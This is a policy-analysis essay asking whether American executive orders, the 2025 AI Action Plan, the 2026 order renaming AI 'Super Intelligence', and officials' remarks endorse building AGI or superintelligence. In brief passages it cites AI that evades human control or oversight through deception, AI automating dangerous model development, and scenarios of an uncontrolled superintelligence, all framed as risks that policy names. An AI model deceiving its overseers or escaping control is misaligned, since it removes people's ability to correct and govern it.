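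Both supporters and critics of AGI tend to assume that official documents rarely mention AGI or superintelligence. None of the stated aims in the main American executive documents up to August 2026 includes either term, and Trump's published orders and plans don't use them anywhere. Some passages come close to the idea, though, and several foreign governments have used the terms.

### Ten American documents

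President Biden's Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (October 2023), set out how federal agencies should promote and govern AI. His *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave separate instructions to the armed forces and intelligence agencies. Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

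Trump signed four of his orders in 2025. Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025) made AI dominance national policy and led to the Action Plan. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, keeps a copy of the plan's recommendations (*2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). On the day the plan came out, Trump signed Order 14320 (Federal Register, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, 2025). In November he signed Order 14363 (Federal Register, *Launching the Genesis Mission*, 2025), which began a programme to apply AI to science. In December he signed Order 14365, which was aimed at state AI laws.

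The remaining three date from 2026. In March, the administration proposed legislation to Congress in a document that the database lists as AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Order 14409 of 2 June, reproduced in AGORA's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), deals mainly with computer security. A new national security memorandum then replaced Biden's, and the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* is a fact sheet about the new one.

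| Document | Stated aim | Definition of AI | AGI or superintelligence | "Frontier" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 14110, 30 October 2023 | Advance and govern AI under eight principles | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Not in its aims or definitions | Not in its aims or definitions |
| National Security Memorandum, 24 October 2024 | Lead in safe, secure and trustworthy AI, use it for national security, and develop international governance | Same, by way of Order 14110 | No | Yes, with a definition |
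| Order 14179, 23 January 2025 | Sustain and enhance global AI dominance | 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | No | No |
| AI Action Plan, 23 July 2025 | Achieve global dominance in AI | None | No | Yes, often |
| Order 14320, 23 July 2025 | Extend AI leadership by exporting American AI | None | No | Yes, for capabilities |
| Order 14363, 24 November 2025 | Speed up scientific discovery with AI | None | No | Only in calling AI a "frontier of scientific discovery" |
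| Order 14365, 11 December 2025 | Sustain dominance through light national rules | None | No | No |
| Legislative framework, 20 March 2026 | Ensure American AI dominance and protect children, creators and communities | None | No | Yes, for models and their developers |
| Order 14409, 2 June 2026 | Promote AI innovation and security | None | No | Yes, for models with advanced hacking ability |
| National security memorandum, June 2026 | Give the military and intelligence agencies the most advanced AI | None in the fact sheet | Not in the fact sheet | The fact sheet mentions an "AI frontier" |

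The search could not cover the classified annex to Biden's memorandum, and a fact sheet may leave out something in the memorandum it summarises. The count stops in August 2026 because Order 14434 made "Super Intelligence" the executive branch's name for AI in September 2026, and after that a search for the words alone would be misleading.

Even so, the strategies consistently leave out any term for how capable the technology should become. They use "frontier" for capabilities, models and the companies that make them, and "dominance", "supremacy" or "leadership" for the country's position.

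### A definition with no upper limit

Order 14179 uses the definition of AI in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code, as Biden's order did. Congress enacted the definition on 1 January 2021. The Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter defines AI as a machine-based system that works towards human-defined objectives. Such a system uses inputs from machines and people to perceive an environment, turn those perceptions into models through automated analysis, and use the models to formulate options for information or action.

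Both a spam filter and an AGI could fit Congress's definition, so it sets no upper limit on ability. Only the phrase "human-defined objectives" might exclude anything, since a superintelligence that had escaped control and was pursuing its own goals would not be working towards objectives that people had defined. The phrase closely matches a definition that the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, adopted in 2019. In 2023 the OECD dropped "human-defined" and referred to "explicit or implicit" objectives, which covers goals that a system picks up in training without anyone writing them down. Congress's definition still has the older wording.

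On the most natural reading, the statute's definition of AI includes AGI and superintelligence. Its reference to human-defined objectives is a weak reason to exclude them, because a system that *can* pursue such objectives qualifies even if it also does other things. Also, nobody who sets out to build superintelligence plans for it to escape human control.

That does not make them part of the goal. The definition in Order 14179 identifies the field in which the United States wants to be dominant, but not how far American companies have to advance that field for the country to count as dominant. The definition also applies only "for the purposes of this order", and Trump's other orders in the table leave AI undefined.

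### Flourishing, competitiveness and security

Under the purpose test, Order 14179 covers superintelligence only if building it would serve the order's three purposes, which are human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. Trump did not rank them. Competitiveness and security are mostly relative to other countries. More capable AI usually helps with both as long as people can control it, so both fit well with the arguments of people like Aschenbrenner. Human flourishing is about how well people's lives go, and a country can get ahead of its rivals without improving its people's lives. If AI did nearly all paid work, American companies might be extremely competitive while many Americans had lost their incomes and much of what they valued about their days. Whether they flourished would depend on how the country shared the proceeds and what they did with their time.

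The officials who introduced the Action Plan repeated the three purposes. They predicted new materials, drugs and sources of energy, which they called an industrial revolution. They also predicted new forms of education and media, and a renaissance in which people would read ancient scrolls once thought unreadable and make breakthroughs in mathematics. AI was already helping with several of these things in 2025. The list is ambitious, but in it people still discover, learn and create. The officials did not suggest that machines might take over these activities or that people might hand over the running of the country.

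The Action Plan's introduction comes close to setting a limit when it says that AI will improve Americans' lives "by complementing their work—not replacing it". OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Such systems could complement people's work for a while, but employers would have an obvious reason to replace people with them. If the sentence in the Action Plan states part of the government's goal, OpenAI's version of AGI fits that goal badly.

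But the sentence reads more like a forecast or a reassurance than a restriction. The plan also recommends rapid retraining for people who lose their jobs because of AI, and it directs the Defense Department to list the tasks it most wants to automate and to switch permanently to automation when it succeeds. Officials who wanted to rule out AI that replaces workers would be unlikely to recommend this. The sentence is still evidence against the claim that the administration had publicly embraced machines that do most human work, because it shows that the administration told the public in 2025 that it expected something else.

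### Passages that favour a broad reading

The phrase that best suits the argument that official backing covers AGI is in the introduction to Order 14320, where Trump wrote that the United States must "lead in developing general-purpose and frontier AI capabilities". AGI would be general-purpose and, when it arrived, at the frontier. If a government wants to lead in developing frontier capabilities and sets no limit on them, its support seems to extend to new capabilities as the frontier advances.

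The rest of the order is about getting other countries to adopt American technology, which is the second goal in the same sentence. The country must *not only* lead in these capabilities but also achieve that adoption. The policy section commits the government to supporting the deployment of American AI abroad. The order also sets up a programme in which groups of companies offer foreign buyers packages of chips, data systems, models, security measures and applications. Agencies can support the chosen packages with loans, guarantees, investments and insurance against political risk. A company could use all of this help to sell the models it already has. The term "general-purpose" doesn't point to AGI either, because Biden's 2024 memorandum had already applied "increasingly general-purpose" to large language models.

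The Action Plan begins its first recommendations with the statement that "America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world". If China built a superintelligence, the United States could meet this demand only by building a more powerful one. The statement therefore gives the necessity argument some support in official policy, at least if a rival builds superintelligence first. If nobody builds it, however, the United States can have the most powerful systems without it.

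The plan also emphasises the use of AI. It says that slow adoption, particularly in large organisations, often holds AI back, rather than a shortage of models. The White House's summary of the plan adds that growth, jobs and scientific advances ultimately come from the uses of technology. This supports the view that AI has several frontiers.

A less famous passage in the plan is probably the best evidence for the broad reading, because it calls for more capable AI regardless of what rivals are doing. The plan predicts that future breakthroughs will change what AI can do as much as large language models did, and says the United States should be the leading pioneer of them. It recommends that the government prioritize research into "new and transformative paradigms that advance the capabilities of AI". Because this recommendation is about federal research funding, it carries more weight than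 a phrase in an introduction. It sets no limit on how capable the AI should become, so someone who reached AGI with such a grant could fairly say that the government had paid for that kind of work.

Still, a grant for new paradigms is open-ended, like most basic research. A government can fund ageing research to help people live longer, healthier lives without aiming to end death. The Action Plan next recommends research into interpreting and controlling AI. It says that the inner workings of frontier systems are "poorly understood" and that this makes them hard to use where lives are at stake. The plan calls for more capability and more control together, but does not say what should happen if capability comes first.

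### A Manhattan Project for science

In November 2024 the China commission asked Congress for a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. A year later Trump wrote in Order 14363 that the moment called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", and he gave the job to the Department of Energy, which grew out of that project. Read alone, that sentence could suggest that he had accepted the commission's advice.

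He had borrowed the comparison for a different purpose. The Genesis Mission is meant to speed up science by training AI models on the government's large collections of scientific data. Trump told the energy secretary to list at least 20 national challenges within 60 days, in fields such as biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy and semiconductors. The secretary was to try to demonstrate a first version of the mission's computing platform on at least one of them within 270 days. The annual reports are to cover the platform's use, scientific advances, publications and prototypes, none of which would show whether the country was closer to AGI.

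This is fairly strong evidence for the narrow reading. When the president launched a large national AI project, he compared it to the Manhattan Project but chose a different goal from the one a congressional commission had publicly proposed when making the same comparison. This is stronger evidence than the absence of AGI from a general strategy, because a programme with deadlines needs to state its purpose.

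The mission could still bring AGI closer, even though AGI is not its goal. It is supposed to create AI agents that "test new hypotheses, automate research workflows" and speed up breakthroughs, and Trump also hoped for dramatically faster development of AI itself. Agents that could automate research in semiconductors and computing might help OpenAI with the automated AI researcher it is building. Congress would have to fund the mission, since the order depends on available appropriations.

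### Freedom to build

Two other documents favour AI developers by removing obstacles. In one of them, Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, Trump said the country was in a race for "supremacy" during "the earliest days of this technological revolution". He evidently expected AI to advance much further. He concluded that American companies must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation, so he had the Justice Department challenge state AI laws.

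In its legislative framework of March 2026, the administration asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, on the grounds that development crosses state borders and affects foreign policy and national security. States could still enforce general laws against fraud and decide where data centres go. But if Congress agreed, a state presumably could not stop a company within its borders from building superintelligence. The administration also asked Congress not to create a new federal body to regulate AI.

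Together, these proposals would give developers of superintelligence a great deal of legal freedom, but they would give the same freedom to a company making better tutoring software, so they are weak evidence that superintelligence was the goal. The administration's stated complaints were about a patchwork of 50 sets of rules and a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination that it thought might force models to give false answers. It wanted permission for AI development in general. The framework was also only a proposal to Congress, so it shows what the administration wanted, not what Congress had agreed to.

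### Loss of control, named as a danger

Of the American documents, Order 14110 comes closest to describing superintelligence, and it does so in a list of dangers. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a large, broadly useful model that performs very well, or could easily be modified to perform very well, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy or public health. The definition, reprinted in the notes to the U.S. Code, gives as examples helping amateurs make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

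In 2023, Executive Order 14110 gave the US government an official category for AI that might escape human control, and marked it for extra scrutiny. A model could fall into this category without being superintelligent. But the main reason people give for not building superintelligence is the fear that it would deceive its overseers, and the order was plainly written with knowledge of that fear.

Biden's memorandum went further and directed the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, to arrange voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to check whether a model could carry out malicious behaviour autonomously or automate the development of other models with dangerous abilities. The second ability is close to recursive self-improvement. The memorandum thus listed one form of AI that builds AI among the threats to national security, although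 developers describe such AI as a milestone.

The Biden administration wanted the United States to stay ahead. Officials expected AI to keep becoming more powerful and general, and they told agencies to help companies with talent, electricity and computing. But they said they would measure success by the country's leadership in developing global norms as well as by its technology. Order 14110 also stated that leadership "is not measured solely by the technological advancements our country makes", which directly contradicts the premise that leading in AI means having its most advanced form. Trump revoked the order less than 15 months after it was issued, so it is better evidence of what "leadership" can mean than of what Trump means by it.

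Biden's memorandum defined a frontier model by how close it came to the best scores on general tests of reasoning, science and overall capability. Trump's administration set a narrower threshold in June 2026. Under Order 14409, the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models" using a classified test of their hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The arrangement is voluntary, and Trump added that nothing in that section of the order authorises a compulsory licence for developing or releasing a model.

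This weakens the continuity argument, because the government set a capability threshold when it had a practical reason to, and could have set another at AGI but did not.

The national security memorandum that followed might rule out one use of superintelligence. According to a White House fact sheet, the armed forces and intelligence agencies must make sure that the AI systems they field are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear accountability running up to the president. An AI that nobody could steer would fail that requirement, however powerful it was. The requirement applies only to fielding, though, so a company could build such a system without breaking it. The fact sheet also promises new high-security computing facilities for "future AI systems at scale" and a technological advantage over every adversary, so it offers some support for both readings.

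### A Chinese phrase with two translations

The necessity argument relies on a belief about superintelligence and on the belief that China is trying to build AGI. If China is not trying to, the United States has less reason to hurry. People who think China is trying to often cite a meeting on 28 April 2023, at which the Politburo, the couple of dozen officials who lead the Chinese Communist Party, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*.

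*Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* means "general" or "in general use". Together they form the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence (AGI), but the phrase can equally mean general-purpose AI, such as a chatbot that drafts letters and writes code. If the party leadership meant AGI, it endorsed the developers' goal by name, which no American document in the table does. If it meant general-purpose AI, it was acknowledging that ChatGPT, released five months earlier, was important.

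Other Chinese uses of the phrase help somewhat to clarify its meaning. A month later, Beijing's city government published measures to promote *tongyong rengong zhineng*. One heading refers to large models as an example of the technology, and much of the document is about computing power, training data and uses in fields such as medicine and finance. This fits the reading "general-purpose AI". But the same measures encourage research into alternative routes, including AI modelled on the brain. The phrase also appears in the name of a Beijing research institute, founded in 2020, whose director openly wants machines with human-like general intelligence.

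Given the timing, "general-purpose AI" is probably a better translation of what the Politburo meant than "AGI", but the Chinese term covers both, so the officials did not have to choose. Some may have been thinking of today's chatbots and others of something far more advanced, so there may be no single meaning that they all intended. The wording therefore cannot establish either that China has a crash programme to build AGI or that it has no interest in AGI.

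Even on the stronger translation, the Politburo asked for attention to both the technology's development and its risks, and set no deadline or test of success. China's more detailed plans set targets for AI innovation and adoption instead. A 2017 plan aims to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. The State Council's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 calls for AI agents and smart devices to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet both adoption targets with cheap, competent models and never build anything that matched a person across most intellectual work.

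### South Korea, Britain and the European Union

South Korea is the clearest exception to the claim that governments avoid naming AGI as a goal. In January 2025 its science ministry announced that it would seek approval for a research programme of about 1 trillion won, then roughly $700 million, to develop core technology for AGI. The Korean term has the same double meaning as the Chinese one, but the ministry also used the English initials.

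AGI is still only one part of South Korean policy. The government's headline aim is to rank among the world's top three AI powers. In 2025 it began a competition to build national AI models and asked the teams to reach at least 95% of the performance of leading foreign models. Teams must stay close to the frontier to meet that target, but they don't have to move beyond it.

Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 stated that the government took seriously the long-term risk of AGI whose aims did not match people's. The AI Opportunities Action Plan, published in January 2025, shifted the emphasis to growth. Matt Clifford, the technology investor who wrote the plan, said that AI systems increasingly matched or surpassed humans at a range of tasks, and he expected rapid progress to continue. He recommended that Britain make AI as well as buy it, and expand public computing power twentyfold by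 2030. He wanted Britain to benefit from very capable AI, but he did not make AGI a national goal.

The European Commission's AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 came closer to naming AGI as a goal than the American Action Plan did, at least in words. The Commission expected the next generation of frontier models to bring a leap towards AGI that would match human capabilities, so it planned to fund European "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips, to train models on that scale. But it presented AGI as where the technology was heading, and said the gigafactories were meant to keep Europe competitive and make it less dependent on others. Its Apply AI strategy, published that October, is about getting European industries and public services to use AI.

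European law also distinguishes general-purpose AI from artificial general intelligence, two ideas that the Chinese phrase combines. The EU's AI Act regulates "general-purpose" models, meaning those that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and dozens of existing models qualify. The Commission used "artificial general intelligence" for something that did not exist yet.

American officials could also have used either term. Trump used "general-purpose" in Order 14320, and the China commission's first recommendation to Congress had mentioned AGI eight months earlier. Governments in Seoul, London and Brussels have all used the term AGI, as a research target, a risk or a forecast, which makes it less likely that American strategies omit it because it is too speculative for official documents. The omission looks more like a choice, though officials may have wanted to avoid an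 argument about AGI rather than to reject it.

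## The 2026 order that renamed artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence"

American officials kept the word "superintelligence" out of their main AI strategies until the autumn of 2026. Then, on 29 September, Trump signed Executive Order 14434, the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which requires federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence", or SI. The order's text does not show that the United States has adopted the developers' most ambitious goal, though its title might suggest so.

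Trump had tried out the name a week earlier at the UN General Assembly, where he argued that "artificial" made the technology sound fake. He then asked his followers on Truth Social, his social media platform, to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence". "Super intelligence" won 65% of more than 50,000 votes, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. Before Trump signed the order, Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, pointed out that the name was already in use as "an existing term of art".

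### What the order changes

Trump gave his reasons in section 1. He wrote that today's frontier systems "do much more than imitate or automate discrete aspects of human intelligence", according to the full text in the Hindustan Times. He said they increasingly amplify human ingenuity and, as they improve, represent "a new era of Super Intelligence". He was therefore renaming existing systems, and did not claim that they surpass the best humans or ask anyone to build machines that do.

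He also wrote that these systems far exceed what people had in mind when they first used the term "artificial intelligence". That understates the ambitions of the field's founders. John McCarthy used the term in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop at Dartmouth College, in which he and his co-authors conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence. Their conjecture is closer to AGI than anything in Trump's order.

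Under section 2, agencies must use the new terms in letters, websites, reports and policy documents. They don't have to change older regulations, contracts or presidential orders, so Order 14179 still contains the phrase "AI dominance". The law firm Wiley reports in a commentary on Mondaq that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops voluntary AI standards, has announced that it is updating its communications.

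Section 3(a) of the order defines "Super Intelligence" as anything that meets the existing definition of artificial intelligence in section 9401(3) of title 15. That definition covers systems ranging from a spam filter to a possible AGI.

Section 3(b) suggests that this definition may be temporary. It gave Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, until 28 November 2026, 60 days, to propose a statutory definition that "reflects the capabilities described in section 1". He also had to assess whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing one, and suggest matching changes to other statutes. At the start of December there was no public sign of a proposal, but Kratsios may have met the deadline privately. Arnold & Porter point out that the order does not specify whether the proposal will be public.

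### Putting the old name back

Under section 3(a), Trump's October promise that America would keep leading the world in "Super Intelligence" refers to AI. The new name does not change the scope of his support for AI leadership. Replacing one name with the other is safer here than it was with Oedipus, because Trump ordered the change himself and knows that both names refer to the same thing.

The definition applies only "for purposes of this order", and a social media post is not an agency document. But Trump uses the words in the same way in his posts. On 27 October he asked when The Wall Street Journal would start using the term SI instead of artificial intelligence, which he called "a very bad and inaccurate name". He was asking the newspaper to rename a technology it already wrote about.

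The substitution is especially useful for reading a post from early November, which RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces. The post is probably an endorsement of building data centres, although the phrase "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence" sounds like a clear endorsement of superintelligence out of context. Nothing in the post compares a machine with a human being. Trump went on to promise to work with states that want to become rich "by having them", and added, "They are GOLD", apparently referring to data centres. These were unpopular, and in a Quinnipiac University poll 73% of people said they would oppose a new one in their community.

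### Whether the name points to more capable systems

The new name could be a sign that the order points towards systems more capable than today's, and that the definition in section 3(a) is a placeholder. Trump chose a term that already had an ambitious meaning, justified it by the technology's "rapidly advancing capabilities", and asked for a new definition that would reflect them. Wiley's lawyers give this reading some support. They think the order changes terminology and not scope for now, but that the administration may later expand the legal definition to include frontier technologies.

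Jason Blazakis, a critic of the change, reaches a similar conclusion. In a Talking Points Memo opinion article, *Trump’s Move to Rename Artificial Intelligence to ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026), he argues that the change affects more than the name, because "superintelligence" already has a meaning among researchers. In his view, Trump has stepped into a dispute about whether superintelligent machines would bring utopia or disaster. Blazakis is right about what the word usually means, but Trump announced his own definition, so his use of the word does not by itself endorse what other people mean by it.

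The promised definition is a better argument, though its strength depends on what Kratsios proposes. The capabilities in section 1 are those of systems already in use in 2026, so a definition based only on them would not require superintelligence. The existing definition already covers more powerful machines, so Congress would not need to expand it. A narrower definition would make more difference. If Congress defined "Super Intelligence" as AI that outperforms experts at most scientific work, official promises to lead the world in it would be promises about very capable systems, and the term would no longer be interchangeable with "AI".

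Only Congress can change the statute, and the Democrats who won both chambers in November have little reason to write Trump's slogan into law. But section 3(a) allows a later presidential action to replace the definition for the executive branch, so readers will need to check which definition was in force when an official made a statement.

His motives also count against the ambitious reading. The Hindustan Times describes the new name as an attempt to improve negative public perceptions of AI. Liz Huston, a White House spokesperson, defended it, saying it "reflects the full promise and opportunities of this technology". Choosing a name to make a technology more popular does not necessarily set a goal for research. Section 1 does show that Trump welcomes continued improvement and has named no point at which it should stop. This supports the argument that leading at a moving frontier includes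 AGI, but the AI Action Plan had already given that argument similar support without the new name.

### An accord about safeguards

On the day he signed the order, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and Nvidia, and with Elon Musk for xAI. Its subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, the signatories come closest to stating a goal in the opening, where they hope to build "a positive future for the American people and the world".

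The rest is about safeguards. The signatories agreed that companies training and deploying frontier models should monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, and prevent them from hacking into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, an independent outside auditor should too, and an independent board committee should oversee everything. The Accord does not create a common auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Trump called it "almost like a constitution" and "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable.

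A company could keep all four commitments whether or not it tried to build superintelligence. Lazar and Pascal would call these guardrails without a green light. But the Accord is based on the assumption that the companies will keep training models, so it is good evidence that the government permits this work. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) gives the terms of the day as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". "Press ahead" is a journalist's summary of the president's attitude, while "police yourselves" is what the companies signed.

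The signatories may not have understood the title in the same way. Zuckerberg, who signed for Meta, has used superintelligence to mean AI that surpasses people, whereas Trump uses the term for AI as a whole. The difference does little harm within the Accord because its commitments are about "frontier models", which already exist. It could do more harm if a signatory later cited the title as proof that the president approved of superintelligence.

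### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. He wrote that it would keep America in the lead and "protect the interests, and improve the lives, of all Americans". Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the force is not a research laboratory. That makes it very different from the AGI project that the China commission proposed in 2024.

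The White House has released little detail, so most of what is known about the Force's charter comes from the press. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the Force's members will examine the risks of AI to finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services and the water supply. They will also consider whether AI laboratories should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass safeguards. Their report to Trump will cover subjects including civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible costs of excessive regulation. The report is due on 1 February 2027, counting 120 days from the announcement, though the Force may continue after that.

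Nearly all of these tasks are about managing risk. None addresses whether the country wants AGI or superintelligence, although the members could raise that question when they discuss standards for advanced models. Even then, they could only advise the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the Force lacks a durable strategy backed by congressional authorisation. Without that authorisation, the Force also cannot give Congress's backing to any goal.

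Clayton's own remarks are more ambiguous. "The risk of not being first is high," he told The Wall Street Journal, adding that being first would help the United States deal with the risks. Being first could mean staying ahead of other countries in AI or building superintelligence before they do. Clayton was explaining that Trump wanted the country to secure a lead, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, so he probably meant staying ahead. But Kuiken of the China commission had used much the same argument for being the first mover on AGI, and the Force's name makes it easy to interpret Clayton's remarks that way too.

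### How the shared word could mislead

The government's 2026 statements in favor of "Super Intelligence" show only that it supported AI, but a company that built a superintelligence could later use them to defend itself. Before a congressional committee in 2031, for example, its lawyers could accurately quote the president saying he was "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence", an accord on Super Intelligence that he signed, and his promise that America would lead the world in it.

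The capital letters do little to prevent confusion, because nobody can hear them in a speech and newspapers often drop them. Official archives could also mislead people. Agencies leave older documents unchanged, so a search of federal records will find "Super Intelligence" rarely before September 2026 and often afterwards, as though the government had changed its goal that autumn.

In October Trump wrote that the White House considers anyone who says "Artificial Intelligence" instead of "Super Intelligence" to be "THE ENEMY", and he later promised to ban the old term from all relevant documents. Few people outside the government seem to want the new name. Adam Kinzinger, a former Republican congressman, replied to a later Trump post that he would "immediately disregard" anyone who backed the phrase, according to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump Derided as 'Delusional' Over 'Super Intelligence'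 Mandate Threat*. Billy Binion, a reporter for the magazine Reason, compared Trump with the progressives whom conservatives accuse of policing language. Such resistance limits confusion in everyday speech, but if hardly anyone outside the executive branch uses the phrase, it will be most common in the documents people consult to find out what the government endorsed.

Companies may also have to use the term. On 28 November, the day the new definition was due, Trump claimed that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, would soon make it mandatory. The SEC could issue guidance or question companies about their filings, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), but a binding rule would probably need a formal process and might violate the First Amendment. If the SEC did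 require the term, a company that sells customer-service chatbots might have to tell investors that it sells super intelligence, and anyone who knew what researchers mean by the term would think the company was lying.

The new name can more easily distort polls. Suppose a pollster asks whether the United States should lead the world in super intelligence. One person thinks of ChatGPT and says yes, while another thinks of a machine that nobody can control and says no. The pollster would record a disagreement even if they agreed about both technologies. A question about banning superintelligence could mislead in either direction, because some people would oppose the ban for fear of losing their chatbots and others would support it because they dislike data centres. Someone could also misreport Trump's Truth Social vote as showing that 65% of participants backed super intelligence, when they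 had only chosen between two names.

The order's definition does not apply where the law provides otherwise, so if Congress passed a ban on superintelligence like the one Sanders and Casar proposed, courts would use the statute's definition. Before the vote, however, an opponent could claim that the bill outlawed "Super Intelligence" and cite the executive branch's definition, which includes spam filters. If Congress also adopted the new name in its existing AI statutes, federal law could fund Super Intelligence in one chapter and prohibit superintelligence in another. Legislators can reduce the confusion by defining what they want to ban by comparison with human ability, since the order's definition makes no such comparison.

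## What officials and Congress have said about AGI and superintelligence by name

Officials often speak more freely in interviews and posts than in strategies, and several members of Congress have written AGI or superintelligence into bills. Since Trump's speech to the UN on 22 September 2026, an official who says "superintelligence" usually just means AI. A comparison with human ability is the best sign that the speaker means something more. When Trump and his officials have talked about AGI or superintelligence in the researchers' sense, they have mostly doubted that it is near or dangerous. A few of their remarks are warnings, and none clearly endorses building it.

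### What Trump heard at the Stargate launch

On 21 January 2025, Trump hosted the launch of Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle to spend up to $500 billion on American data centres. "For AGI to get built here," Altman told him, "we wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr President," according to RTÉ. SoftBank's chief executive, Masayoshi Son, said that AGI was coming very soon but was not the goal, because artificial superintelligence would follow and solve problems that people had never expected to solve.

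Trump signed Order 14179 two days after the launch. The argument from knowledge is stronger here because it no longer depends on the president having read the developers' essays. Two of the men he was helping had told him what they wanted to build. His remarks at the launch were about electricity, construction and keeping data centres in the United States, and he offered to use emergency declarations to speed up the work. Trump heard the goal announced beside him and offered practical help, which goes further than permitting it, but he hasn't said that he shares it.

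Trump had sounded more worried as a candidate. On the YouTuber Logan Paul's podcast in June 2024, he called AI a "superpower" but its capabilities "alarming", according to TIME. Firstpost's *AI Singularity might take place under Trump presidency, AI experts are worried* (2024) reports that he also found "super-duper AI" scary. However, one of his main examples was a deepfake that might start a nuclear war, a danger that comes from people misusing fairly ordinary AI.

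By September 2026, Trump was mocking people who thought AI could "kill us all", according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. In the same speech to the General Assembly, he said that whoever won at "SI" would win overall, which sounds like Aschenbrenner's forecast of a decisive race. But he was also renaming AI in that speech, and he compared it to the Industrial Revolution and the internet, which many countries eventually shared in, including those that started late.

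### Doubts among the president's advisers

Before he joined the government, David Sacks, Trump's first adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, wrote on X that he was unsettled by OpenAI making AGI its mission, because he saw AI as a wonderful tool but AGI as "a potential successor species". This is the plainest warning about AGI from anyone who went on to run the administration's AI policy.

In office, Sacks mostly doubted that AGI was close. In August 2025 he announced that "Doomer narratives were wrong", a claim that Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) sets out at length. One of these narratives was that a single leading model would suddenly take off towards AGI (Fortune, 2025). Sacks instead saw five American companies competing closely. He expected many specialised applications rather than "a single superintelligence capturing all the value", and pointed out that models still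 could not set their own objectives. He added that the race was dynamic and that this could change.

Sacks had signed the introduction to the AI Action Plan less than three weeks before his post, so the post is good evidence of what one signatory meant by calling for global dominance. He does not seem to have meant superintelligence. The post fits the intention test better than anything in the plan itself. Sacks was also pleased that no single company had gained control, which is what would happen if a race to superintelligence left one winner.

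Sriram Krishnan, the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, went further that month. After OpenAI released GPT-5, which disappointed many people, he wrote that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively disproved. When an interviewer asked him in September 2025 what winning the AI race would mean, he answered that "the metric is market share". Axios' *How the White House defines the AI race with China* (2025) reports that he wanted most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. One possible measure was the number of tokens each country's systems process, though he conceded that this would be hard to count for China.

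Krishnan's answer is some of the best evidence for the narrow reading, because he was explaining what the endorsed aim meant and did not include AGI. The United States could win by his measure with the models it had in 2025. Defenders of the inclusion argument can reply that an American AGI would probably gain a very large market share. That is a reason to think AGI would help achieve the aim, but cheaper chips would help too.

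However, both men wrote after a disappointing release, and models have improved a great deal since. Sacks was already the "former AI czar" by June 2026 (Ma 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*), and Krishnan was due to leave at the end of that month (The Next Web, *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Their statements therefore help to interpret the plan of July 2025 but are weak evidence of what the administration wanted by the end of 2026.

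### Vance on keeping control

Vice President JD Vance has said more than Trump about AGI and superintelligence as researchers discuss them. In May 2025 he told the columnist Ross Douthat, in *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump’s Most Controversial Policies* (2025), that he had read "AI 2027", a scenario in which a race between American and Chinese developers leads to superintelligence and, in one ending, to human extinction. When Douthat asked whether the United States could pause if AI became too dangerous, Vance said he didn't know, because China might keep going and end up in charge. Mowshowitz wrote approvingly in *AI #117* that Vance was "actually thinking about it for real".

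Vance gave a reason for not stopping, which is close to the necessity argument. He did not say that the United States should therefore reach superintelligence first, and he sounded unsure what the country should do.

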